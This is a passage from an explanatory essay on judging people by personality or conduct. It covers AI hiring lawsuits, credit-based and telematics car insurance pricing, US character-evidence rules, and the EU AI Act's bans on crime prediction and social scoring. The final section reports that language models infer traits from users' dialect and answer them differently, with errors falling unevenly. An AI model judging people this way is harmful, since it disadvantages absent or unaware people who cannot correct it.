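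### Workday and Eightfold

Neither of the best-known American lawsuits over hiring software is mainly about personality. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that Workday's software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three features at issue: one compares résumés with job postings, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters.

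In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the challenged claims go ahead, including one that Workday's software treats employment gaps as a proxy for disability. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). On 10 November Workday asked the judge not to let applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. The hearing on breaking up the group is scheduled for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

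*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a case about disclosure, was testing as of October 2026 whether AI scores of applicants count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). The Act gives people rights to see and dispute reports that companies compile about them. Those rights would be most useful for correcting a wrong job title or date, and less useful for disputing a low score for steadiness.

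Mobley's claim about employment gaps is still relevant to personality testing because it shows that judging applicants by their records instead of their traits would not remove the disability objection. Anyone can check a two-year gap, but the applicant may have spent that time recovering from an illness.

### People without credentials

Employers' case for personality tests is strongest when an applicant has no work record, or has one that would count against her. Suppose a 24-year-old woman left school without qualifications and has spent four years caring for her father. She can't do a work sample for a job she has never learned, and a program that filters résumés by experience will reject her, even though years of experience barely predict performance. Her answers to a conscientiousness questionnaire are also weak evidence, but they are better than an empty résumé.

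Personality tests may also exclude fewer Black applicants. Sackett and colleagues report that white people score higher on average than Black people by 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive ability tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews, while Black people score 0.07 higher on conscientiousness. If an employer sets a pass mark that half of white applicants reach, and scores follow a bell curve, about 25% of Black applicants will pass the work sample and 53% will pass the conscientiousness test. A work sample can measure skill accurately and still favor people who had more chance to learn the job.

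Employers can narrow these gaps without personality tests. Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, found that dropping cognitive ability tests from a combination of methods usually reduces accuracy little or not at all and makes hiring rates considerably more equal. Employers can also create a record of conduct for applicants who lack one. The Dutch university did this for beginners by teaching them two chapters and then examining them, and a warehouse could do the same with an hour's training and a trial task.

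A trial costs more than a questionnaire, however, and a company with ten thousand applicants can't give one to everybody. It could use a personality test to find promising people among those its résumé filter would reject, and then offer them the trial. This would give the woman who cared for her father a chance she wouldn't otherwise have. The same argument doesn't justify using the questionnaire to turn away experienced people with good references.

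## Should insurers price how people drive or what they are like?

An employer with one vacancy has to reject all but one applicant, but a car insurer can accept nearly everyone and charge them different prices. An insurer's mistake therefore does less damage, because a driver wrongly judged careless can still drive. But most places require drivers to have insurance, so a high enough price can keep someone off the road or tempt them to drive uninsured.

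Insurers can set the price of car insurance by recording how a customer drives or by using other information about her, such as how she has handled her debts.

### What is a fair premium?

*Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report the US Federal Trade Commission wrote for Congress, gives the example of a driver with a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $10,000. The expected cost is $100, and a cautious driver would rather pay that for certain than risk losing $10,000. An insurer can take on the risk because accidents are easier to forecast for a large group than for one driver. If it covers 100,000 such drivers and their accidents are independent, it should expect 1,000 accidents a year, and in 19 years out of 20 the total will fall between about 940 and 1,060.

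Now suppose half the drivers have a 0.5% chance of an accident and the other half have a 1.5% chance. The average cost is still $100. According to the principle of actuarial fairness, each person should pay their own expected cost plus a share of the insurer's expenses. Before expenses, the safer half should pay $50 each and the others $150. The rival idea is that people buy insurance to share risks, so everyone should pay $100. The political scientist Deborah Stone called this the solidarity principle in 1993, when she contrasted the two ideas in health insurance.

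Competition pushes insurers towards actuarial fairness whether or not they believe in it. A company that charged everyone $100 would lose its safer drivers to a rival that offered them $60, and would then lose money on the rest. If a law stops every insurer from using the information that identifies safer drivers, no rival can make them that offer, although they may buy less cover.

Actuarial fairness doesn't determine which information an insurer should use, because nobody has a single expected cost. A forty-year-old nurse might cost $90 a year judged by her age, $140 by her credit and $70 by her driving, and each figure could be the correct average for people who share that feature. Gathering more information doesn't produce a single correct price either, because an insurer that knew exactly who would crash would charge those people $10,000 and everyone else nothing, leaving nobody with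 any insurance.

The principle does rule out price optimisation, charging customers according to how much they are willing to pay. The Consumer Federation of America objects in *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* that loyal customers and people with no time to shop around pay more, whatever their risk. An insurer could use a personality test in the same way to find agreeable people who never haggle. Charging them more would be actuarially unfair even if the test were perfectly accurate.

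### Recording how people drive

Telematics means recording someone's driving through a box in the car, a phone app or the car's own internet connection. The record may include speed, braking, cornering, mileage and time of day. In the language of hiring tests, this record is a "sample" of the person's behaviour rather than a "sign" of an underlying trait.

Roel Verbelen, Katrien Antonio and Gerda Claeskens analysed data from young Belgian drivers in *Unravelling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing* (2018). Knowing how far, when and on what kinds of road people drove improved predictions of how often they would claim, and made the driver's sex redundant as a pricing factor. The data did not cover speed or braking, so the improvement came from where and when people drove rather than how well.

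Telematics can also change how people drive. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman estimated that drivers in an American insurer's voluntary scheme became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. A price based on credit gives people no such reason to drive more safely. They can lower it by paying off a credit card, but that is unlikely to prevent a crash.

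### Predicting claims from debts

A credit-based insurance score predicts someone's insurance claims from their borrowing history. FICO, a company that produces such scores, gives 40% of the weight to payment history, 30% to outstanding debt, 15% to the length of the credit history, 10% to the pursuit of new credit and 5% to the mix of credit types, according to the Miami Herald's *Where Your Credit Score Can and Can't Raise Your Insurance Costs*. FICO estimates that about 95% of car insurers use such scores in states that allow it, according to the association of American state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2024).

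The FTC tested one of these scores on 2000 and 2001 policies from five companies that together had 27% of the market. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers as on the highest-scoring tenth. The ratio was 1.7 after the FTC allowed for other factors, such as age and driving history. Low scorers made more claims, but for most types of cover their claims were about the same size as other people's.

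Four of the five commissioners approved the report. The fifth, Pamela Jones Harbour, said she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", as insideARM reported. The insurers had supplied the policy data themselves, but the FTC found a similar pattern in a separate database of claims. The correlation is therefore hard to dismiss, although the data are now about 25 years old.

The score is still a poor predictor of whether any one driver will make a claim. In the lowest-scoring tenth, there were 12 claims a year for every 100 cars under collision cover, which pays for damage to the customer's own car. So at least 88 of those cars had no claim that year, and their owners paid for being in a group where other people crashed.

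Using the scores raised the predicted risk of African Americans by 10% on average and of Hispanics by 4.2%, while lowering it for non-Hispanic whites and Asians. When the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases were still 8.9% and 3.5%, and the scores also predicted claims within each group, so most of the effect did not come from the scores acting as a proxy for race. But the affected drivers still pay more, and if past discrimination left a family with less money and worse credit, charging it a higher premium is what Hellman calls compounding injustice.

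### Why would debts predict crashes?

The FTC considered several explanations and found too little evidence to choose between them. Only the first in this table concerns personality.

| Explanation | What the score would reveal | What an insurer could check instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent people take care of both their bills and their driving | Temperament | Recorded driving |
| Money worries distract people at the wheel | Circumstances | Recorded driving |
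| People short of money claim for damage that others would pay for themselves | Willingness to claim | Past claims |
| People with low scores put more miles on their cars, perhaps because they share them | Distance driven | Mileage |

In 2007, Patrick Brockett and Linda Golden proposed that credit scores help predict car insurance losses because they reflect a person's psychological makeup. They linked research on the biology and psychology of financial risk-taking with separate research on risky driving. But those studies had mostly looked at different groups of people, so they did not show that the same individuals were reckless with both money and cars.

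Willingness to claim can't easily explain the whole pattern. When a driver damages someone else's car, the other person usually seeks payment, yet the lowest-scoring tenth still cost 1.7 times as much for this kind of damage. Willingness to claim may explain part of it, since a driver with savings can settle a small bill privately.

An insurer could use telematics to test the other explanations by checking whether credit still predicts claims among people who drive equally far and equally carefully. If it doesn't, the insurer no longer needs the credit score. If it does, the result also counts against the temperament theory, because a careless temperament should cause crashes through careless driving. The theory's defenders would have to argue that the telematics device misses some kinds of carelessness, such as daydreaming.

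ConsumerAffairs' *Consumers Dispute FTC Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007) reports that consumer groups responded to the FTC that, without a meaningful connection between credit and losses, insurers could price people by hair colour. But hair colour would first have to predict claims. Even if redheads did claim more often, many people would want to know why before charging them extra. If the reason turned out to be that redheads drove further, it would be fairer to charge everyone by the mile.

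### What lawmakers objected to

Barbara Kiviat, a sociologist at Stanford, studied how American policymakers argued about these scores. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (*American Sociological Review*, 2019), she found that they objected when the score's distinctions did not match ordinary ideas of good and bad behaviour, or when the explanation for the correlation suggested that insurers were holding people responsible for things that were not really their fault.

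Both objections fit the way the scores work. Paying late looks like bad behaviour, but having a short credit history or the wrong mix of loans does not. MoneyGeek's *The Credit Score Tax*, an analysis by a price comparison site, found that in many states poor credit adds more to a premium than a conviction for drink-driving typically does. An actuary could defend this if the claims data supported it, but a driver who has never had an accident will struggle to see why she pays more because losing her job damaged her credit than she would have paid after a drink-driving conviction.

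Policymakers tried to bring prices back into line with what they thought people deserved. Many states now require insurers to make exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances." The NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a chart of state rules, shows that these often include serious illness, divorce, identity theft, the death of a spouse or child, and losing a job for three months or more.

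These exceptions make little sense if a premium should simply match expected cost. A widow whose credit collapsed after her husband's death may be as likely to file a claim as someone who overspent, and if money worries distract drivers, she may be distracted too. Lawmakers who excuse her but not the overspender are treating the premium partly as a penalty for bad conduct. Iowa also lets insurers demand written evidence from her of the death and its effect on her credit.

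The public makes similar distinctions. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate* (2021), Kiviat asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use different kinds of information, including credit scores, web browsing and changes of address. Respondents made strong moral distinctions between these kinds of information, even after Kiviat told them that the data predicted claims or defaults.

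Kiviat discussed her 2023 *Sociological Theory* article, *The Moral Affordances of Construing People as Cases*, with Sage Sociology (2023). According to its subtitle, algorithms and their data "obscure narrative and noncomparative justice". For the widow, this could mean that a program treats her as a case, comparing her two late payments and closed account with other people's, and leaves out the story in which her husband died, her income fell and she then missed two payments. Noncomparative justice concerns what she is due regardless of what other people get, which an insurer can't learn from a score that only ranks her against them.

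Recording conduct doesn't solve this problem. A telematics record may show four sudden stops but not the child who ran into the road. Letting customers explain their driving is also flawed, because articulate customers will give better explanations and some will lie.

### Admiral and the exclamation marks

In November 2016 the British insurer Admiral was about to offer discounts to new drivers who let it analyse their Facebook posts and likes. The software would look for signs of conscientiousness, such as short, concrete sentences, lists, and plans to meet friends at a definite time and place. It would count lots of exclamation marks, or frequent use of "always" and "never", as signs of overconfidence. Admiral said the discounts could be worth up to £350 a year and that nobody would pay more because of their posts.

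Facebook blocked the plan shortly before the launch. Its rules barred companies from using data obtained from Facebook to make decisions about people's eligibility.

Admiral had a better reason than most insurers to look at personality. New drivers have no record, so insurers charge them the high price for their age group, and a discount for conscientiousness might have helped careful teenagers. But even recent language models infer personality only weakly from Facebook posts, and the link between personality and crashes is also weak. Teenagers could also have earned the discount by dropping exclamation marks from their posts, without driving any better. A box in the car could have started recording how they drove on the first day.

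The promise that nobody would pay more was also weaker than it sounded. If most new drivers joined and the conscientious ones got discounts, Admiral would have to make up the lost revenue. The full price could then become a penalty for seeming impulsive or for refusing to show an insurer your posts.

### Two examples from the European Commission

The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) announced non-binding guidance on the EU's AI Act, which bans some forms of social scoring. Two of the guidelines' examples concern insurance. In one, an insurer charges a driver more because telematics shows speeding or unsafe driving. The Commission accepts this if the increase is proportionate to the risky driving. In the other, a life insurer obtains a bank's data on customers' spending and finances, which is irrelevant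 to whether they qualify for cover, and an AI system uses it to recommend refusing customers or charging them more. The Commission considers this unacceptable.

Buying things is as much conduct as driving is. The Commission objects that the spending comes from an unrelated part of life. That test is useful but can be hard to apply. Regular cigarette purchases clearly bear on how long someone will live, even though customers don't expect their bank to tell a life insurer about them. Credit-based car insurance is harder still, because insurers can show a strong correlation between debts and crashes but have no agreed explanation for it. The guidelines say only that risk scoring by insurers is not banned as such.

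"Proportionate" could also mean two things. A premium increase could be proportionate to the risk, so a driver whose speeding raises expected claims by 10% would pay 10% more. Or it could be proportionate to how badly the person behaved, and some driving is risky without being bad.

### What is wrong with watching people drive?

Some telematics schemes count late driving against people because crashes are more common per mile at night. A nurse who drives home from a hospital shift at three in the morning may pay more than someone who drives worse at noon. The forecast may be correct, and driving is something she does, but the hospital sets her hours. An insurer could combine conduct pricing with some sharing of risk by pricing speed and braking but not time of day, and spreading the extra cost of night driving over all its customers.

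A detailed record of someone's trips can also reveal which clinic they visit, where they pray and whose home they stay at overnight. Insurers could avoid collecting most of this if the device calculated a driving score itself, sent only the score and deleted the trips.

Some drivers did not know that anyone was recording them. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in March 2024 that carmakers were passing driving data to LexisNexis, a data broker that produced reports for insurers. One man, whose premium had risen by 21%, obtained his file and found details of 640 trips in the couple's Chevrolet, including sudden braking and fast acceleration. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors of collecting and selling such data without drivers' informed consent. The company settled, agreeing not to give the data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

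Asking drivers for consent is better, but it can become hard to refuse. Suppose that three equally large groups of drivers cost an insurer $50, $100 and $150 a year, and that it charges them all $100. It then offers individual prices to anyone who accepts monitoring. The $50 drivers accept, which raises the average cost of the rest to $125. The $100 drivers now have a reason to accept too, and anyone who still refuses pays $150, however safely they drive. Regulators could prevent this by limiting the discount, but safe drivers would then subsidise others.

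### American rules on credit scores

Most states let car insurers use credit but limit how. Many forbid them to refuse or price a policy on credit alone, or to penalise people for having no credit history. The NAIC's chart and the Miami Herald, which carried a *Newsweek* survey of the rules in April 2026, describe stricter limits in several states:

| State | Rule for car insurance |
|---|---|
| California | Insurers may not use credit |
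| Massachusetts | Insurers may not use credit to set prices or refuse cover |
| Hawaii | Insurers may not base prices on credit ratings |
| Michigan | Insurers may not use a credit score to set prices |
| Maryland | Insurers may use credit to price a new policy, but not to refuse one or raise its price later |
| Oregon | Insurers may use limited credit information at the start, but may not cancel or refuse renewal because of credit |
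| Utah | Credit may not be the only factor at the start, and after 60 days insurers may not use it to cancel or refuse renewal |
| Idaho | The worst credit may not make a premium more than twice what the best credit would |

Counts of states with bans vary because people classify these rules differently. Michigan is especially hard to classify because another part of its law lets insurers use credit information to set premiums if they tell customers. In Washington, the insurance commissioner ordered a three-year ban in 2022, but a state court overturned it before it took effect. Bills to ban or restrict the use of credit in car insurance were pending in Iowa, New York and Pennsylvania in April 2026.

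Idaho's cap is a compromise between the two ideas of fairness. Credit can affect the price, but beyond a certain point other drivers share the cost. How much such a cap matters depends on how much more drivers with poor credit would otherwise pay, and estimates vary. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) found that they paid 115% more than drivers with excellent credit. In 2026, the website NerdWallet estimated the gap at 69%, according to the Miami Herald. The FTC's ratio of 1.7 would justify a gap of about 70% in the part of the premium that pays for claims. If the larger estimate is right and claims still follow the pattern the FTC found, insurers are overcharging people with poor credit even by the standard of actuarial fairness.

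California has gone furthest towards pricing conduct. Its voters decided in 1988 that car premiums should depend mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. In September 2026 the state's insurance commissioner proposed to stop insurers from using marital status, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). But California has been wary of recording how people drive. A bill to let insurers give discounts for good driving behaviour was still going through the legislature in July, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026).

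## Where does the law draw the line?

California's voters wanted car premiums to depend mainly on what drivers do. American courts have had a similar rule for much longer, but it applies only at trial and stops applying once a jury has convicted someone.

### Character at trial

Rule 404 of the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) bars lawyers from using someone's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. It also bars them from using his past acts to prove his character for that purpose. If a man is tried for burgling a shop, the prosecutor may not call a psychologist to testify that he is reckless, or bring up an earlier burglary to suggest that he is prone to burglary.

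The rule therefore restricts the reasoning as well as the evidence. An earlier burglary is conduct, but the prosecutor may not use it as a sign of a trait, even if another court has established it beyond reasonable doubt. He may use it to prove other things, such as motive, knowledge, a plan or identity. For example, if both burglaries involved cutting through the roof with the same unusual tool, the jury may hear about the first because it helps show who committed the second.

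The committee that drafted the rule quoted a California law reform body, which thought that character evidence had "slight probative value" and tempted jurors to reward good people and punish bad ones regardless of what had happened. The research on consistency supports the first point, since a trial usually concerns one act on one occasion, which is what broad traits predict worst. The committee also worried that if courts admitted more character evidence, and people came to think of psychological test results as part of character, lawyers would demand far more mental examinations.

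Most of the exceptions in Rule 404 depend on what evidence the defendant chooses to offer. A man accused of theft may call witnesses to say that he is honest, but the prosecutor may then call others to say that he isn't. A defendant who claims self-defence may offer evidence that the person he hurt was violent. The prosecutor may respond with evidence that the victim was peaceful, or that the defendant is violent himself. Separate rules let lawyers attack a witness's character for truthfulness. Rule 404 also does not apply when character is itself in dispute, as when someone sues a car's owner for lending it to an incompetent driver.

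Congress made a larger exception in 1994 for sexual assault and child molestation cases, in which jurors may hear about earlier offences of the same kind. Federal Evidence Review's *Advisory Committee Notes* point out that Congress did this outside the usual process for making rules of evidence.

Prosecutors can often get past the rule even without an exception. According to *Character Assassination*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, many federal appeals courts have interpreted the permitted purposes broadly and let juries hear about defendants' earlier misdeeds, while a few have become stricter. A judge can tell jurors to consider the first burglary only as evidence of identity, but they will find it hard not to conclude that the man is a burglar.

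### Character after conviction

Once a jury convicts a defendant, the judge may consider nearly everything the jury could not. *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules* of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts decisions about sentencing, bail and probation from Rule 404. The United States Code's *Use of information for sentencing* forbids any limit on what a federal judge may learn about an offender's "background, character, and conduct".

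Judges have long had this freedom. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), a jury convicted a man of murder and recommended life imprisonment, but the judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a background investigation that had turned up facts the jury could not properly have heard. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence and ruled that the defendant had no constitutional right to cross-examine the people who had supplied information about his criminal record. The Court still takes this view of sentencing. In *United States v. Salinas-Cortez*, a federal appeals court quoted the Supreme Court as wanting judges to have "the fullest information possible" about a defendant's life and characteristics.

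One can defend the difference. Jurors at a trial decide whether a man committed a crime, and his character may distract them from the evidence. A judge passing sentence already knows he did it and must decide what to do with him, which may depend on what he is like. But the drafters also worried that people will punish a man for being bad, and that worry applies at least as much to a judge choosing the length of a sentence. Risk scores came into American courts through these later decisions, and Duane Buck's jurors were also deciding on a sentence when they heard how dangerous he was supposed to be.

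### Punishing a status

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robinson v. California* (1962) limits what a state may make a crime. One evening in Los Angeles, a police officer examined Robinson's arms and saw scars and what looked like needle marks. Robinson had not been doing anything illegal when the police approached him, but California made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", with a minimum of 90 days in jail. He denied ever using drugs and blamed the marks on an allergic condition. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict him for being an addict even if they did not believe he had used drugs in the city.

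The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Under California's law, an addict could be arrested at any time until he reformed, even if he had done nothing wrong in the state. Justice Potter Stewart compared this to making it a crime to have a mental illness or leprosy, and wrote that even one day in prison for having a cold would be cruel and unusual punishment.

He also wrote that a state could force addicts into treatment and confine them while it lasted. As long as the state did not treat addiction as a crime, it could therefore take away an addict's liberty because of his condition, as Virginia does with the sex offenders it commits to hospital after their sentences.

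The Court has since kept the ruling narrow. In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), it let Texas punish an alcoholic for being drunk in public, although he argued he could not help it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighth Amendment and Homelessness* (2024), most courts have read the two cases to mean that a state may punish conduct but never "a mere status".

In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction to an Oregon city that fined people for camping on public land and could eventually jail them for up to 30 days. Homeless residents argued they had nowhere else to go. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that the city was punishing an act, and that the same law would apply to a backpacker on holiday. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court upholds ordinances regulating public homeless encampments* explains that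 he did not overturn *Robinson*, but he noted that the Court had never again used it to limit what a state may criminalise.

This test is much cruder than Hart's. Hart asked whether people had a fair opportunity to obey the law, while the Court, in applying this part of the Constitution, requires only an act. The test rules out making impulsiveness a crime. But a judge who adds a year to a burglar's sentence because he is impulsive is formally punishing the burglary, so *Robinson* probably would not prohibit the extra year.

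### Europe's ban on predicting crime

The European Union's AI Act covers the forecasts that these American rules do not. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned some AI systems that predict crimes by individuals. Recital 42, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the reason in words close to Chief Justice Roberts's: people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour".

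The ban itself is much narrower than that principle. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a human being will commit a criminal offence.
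3. It does so based solely on profiling the person, on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

The first condition covers both the company that sells the software and the police force that uses it, but not a detective who judges someone's character without software.

The ban does not cover forecasts about companies, places, or minor administrative offences such as petty traffic violations. Police may use a map of where burglaries are likely. But if software scores a man as a likely burglar because he lives on one of the marked streets, that is a prediction about a person, and the ban may apply.

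The third condition uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The word "solely" means that a system can fall outside the ban if it also uses other information. To stop developers from adding a trivial fact to avoid the ban, the European Commission expects the other information to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

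The article ends with an exclusion that lets police use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. This normally means they already have a reasonable suspicion. The facts have to come first, so an officer can't make a banned system lawful by approving its scores afterwards.

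The guidelines give examples on both sides of the line:

| System | What it relies on | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Police forecast of who will commit terrorism | Age, nationality, address, type of car, marital status | Banned |
| Tax authority's search for likely tax criminals | Dual nationality, birthplace, number of children, inferences that are hard to check | Normally banned |
| Police scoring of children as future offenders | Their relationships and the risk levels of friends, siblings and parents | Probably banned |
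| Investigation of two suspected robbers | Online chats about buying weapons, movements of their cars, crime locations | Allowed |
| Advice on a prisoner's early release | Past offences and signs of rehabilitation, supported by a personality assessment | Allowed |
| Advice on detention before trial | A tool trained on criminal histories, age group, social behaviour, income and employment | Allowed |

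These are illustrations, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. But the last two examples show how much the ban still allows. A prison may consult an AI assessment of a man's personality before deciding whether to release him, and a judge may consult a tool that takes account of income. Jorgensen would forbid the use of income because it penalises disadvantage.

### What the Act means by personality

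Recital 42 lists nationality, birthplace, home address, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of "personality traits or characteristics". Psychologists would not call any of these personality traits. They also have little in common, since people choose their cars but not their birthplaces, and may or may not choose their debts.

The European Commission defines the category even more broadly. In explaining the separate ban on social scoring, it treats personality characteristics as more or less the same as personal characteristics, which it says include performance at work and "behaviour". It wants the two bans to be read consistently, so on its reading a good deal of conduct counts as personality.

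The ban makes more sense as a line between facts linked to a crime and everything else about a person. Duff drew almost the same line when he argued that only a man's own crimes entitle the state to treat him as dangerous. This line is easier to defend than a strict division between conduct and personality, because buying an expensive car is conduct but is no better evidence of terrorism than an answer on a personality questionnaire. The wording is still misleading, because someone who read only the phrase "personality traits" would expect the rule to be about temperament and might not realise that it covers a database of addresses and cars.

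### Ways around the ban

The easiest way to avoid the ban is to add a criminal record to the assessment. Suppose two men get the same high score for impulsiveness, but only the second has a conviction for assault. The ban prevents police from using software that labels the first man a likely offender from his score alone, but they may be able to use software that combines the second man's score with his conviction. The guidelines don't limit how much the impulsiveness score can then contribute to the result. A court might decide that an old conviction for a minor offence isn't substantial enough, but until a court rules on this, police and developers have to guess which convictions are sufficient.

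COMPAS would probably be lawful on this basis if a European court used it, and so would OxRec, the Dutch probation tool. The European Commission cited OxRec in a footnote when describing the opportunities that crime prediction offers, a year before Dutch inspectors reported that its formulas had been swapped.

There is a reasonable case for the word "solely". Without it, the Act might stop probation services from using AI versions of tools such as STABLE-2007, which improves forecasts of sex offenders' reoffending by considering their traits and relationships as well as their records. The Act still classes tools that police or other law enforcement bodies use to predict offending as high-risk. Among other requirements, trained people must supervise these tools and have the authority to stop them.

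Those duties have not started yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises. For systems of this kind, they now begin on 2 December 2027. Until then, a tool that falls outside the ban because it counts convictions is also not subject to most of the safeguards that were supposed to make its use acceptable.

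Another gap is that the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence agency could run the terrorism forecast that the guidelines forbid the police to run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a developer who supplies one system for both national security and law enforcement must comply with the Act. But preventing terrorism can be either, and the paper criticises the guidelines for not making clear, in their discussion of this ban, where law enforcement ends and national security begins.

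Businesses are mostly free of the ban too. It can apply to a company that predicts crime for the police or because a law requires it to, such as a bank looking for money launderers. It doesn't apply to a company that assesses customers to protect its own interests, if the risk of crime is only incidental. A shop that tests would-be cashiers for honesty would probably argue that it wants reliable staff and that theft is only one of the things it hopes to avoid.

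### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c), the ban on social scoring, covers businesses as well as governments and isn't limited to crime. It concerns AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The ban applies if the resulting score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the person's behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

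Scoring people by their conduct can also be illegal. The European Commission gives the example of a town that scores residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those who score badly. The score counts such things as late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and too little volunteering. All of this is conduct that somebody could check, but the town still breaks the law because library books have nothing to do with benefits and the penalty is far too heavy.

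In another example, a labour agency scores unemployed people to decide who gets help finding work. It may consider age and education, but not marital status, chronic illness or addiction. Poland abandoned a similar system after a ruling that it was unconstitutional. By contrast, an online shop may offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return things, because the data and the reward both concern shopping and everyone else can still use the ordinary returns process.

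Having a human make the decision is less likely to avoid this ban than the crime ban, because the score doesn't have to be the only cause of the bad treatment. It only has to play a sufficiently important part.

The test of proportion is hard to apply to a personality score. If software infers from a woman's posts that she is careless, and a landlord turns her down, there may be no careless act to compare with the refusal. The guidelines accept evaluations for a specific, lawful purpose that use relevant data and lead to justified treatment. They don't adopt the reading that any penalty is out of proportion when the person has done nothing, which would forbid many ordinary personality tests. An employer who gives applicants a questionnaire about work could say that the data come from the context in which it uses them, and that a single test isn't an evaluation over time. An employer who ran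 years of holiday posts through a language model would find both arguments much harder to make.

The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left both bans unchanged. It amended Article 5 only to add rules on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the bans in Article 5, which makes up *Chapter II* of the Act, risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

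### Profiling and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no general rule against judging personality, and its definition of profiling covers both reliability and behaviour. Article 22 does give people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if these have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. A typical example is refusing someone a loan.

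Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicitly agreed to by the person. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's agreement, they can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

Companies might have avoided Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA estimated how likely people were to repay their debts by grouping them with others who had similar characteristics. The European Commission takes the ruling to mean that such a score can itself be an automated decision, even if a different organisation makes the final choice.

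A separate directive covers police and criminal courts. It forbids profiling that discriminates on the basis of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health. Privacy law can also apply to tools that the AI Act's ban doesn't cover. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the investigation of OxRec found that the tool broke privacy legislation.

Some EU laws avoid having to define personality by specifying what information a decision-maker may use. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers by their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and forbids them to get information from social networks. A lender therefore can't base a loan decision on a personality score derived from Facebook posts, whether or not posting counts as conduct.

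The AI Act and the GDPR are aimed at organisations, and both make exceptions for purely personal activities. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her new neighbour is honest, and keeps the answer to herself, is therefore unlikely to break either law. The company that runs the chatbot can't rely on the same exceptions.

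## What should a language model do when asked to judge a person?

The woman who asks a chatbot about her new neighbour probably breaks no law. The chatbot could answer by calling the neighbour dishonest or by helping her think about what he has done. Other users have more at stake, or more power over the person they ask about. Another woman describes an unhappy evening and asks whether her boyfriend is a narcissist. An employer pastes in two applications and asks which applicant is more trustworthy. A police unit supplies a young man's social media posts and asks for a risk rating from one to ten.

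The people being judged are absent and may never learn that anyone asked, so they can't correct a mistake. An employer can call a former manager and a judge can hear from the defendant, but a chatbot often has only what the user typed.

Models can also judge people when nobody has asked them to. A chatbot may pick up clues about its user from spelling, dialect or tone and answer differently than it would for somebody else, and the user sees only the answer they were given.

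Since models infer traits only weakly from ordinary text, many of these judgments will be wrong. Studies of dialect show that the mistakes don't fall on people at random, which makes them more worrying.

### Judging people by their dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The researchers paired about 2,000 of the tweets with translations into standard American English. One version might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent".

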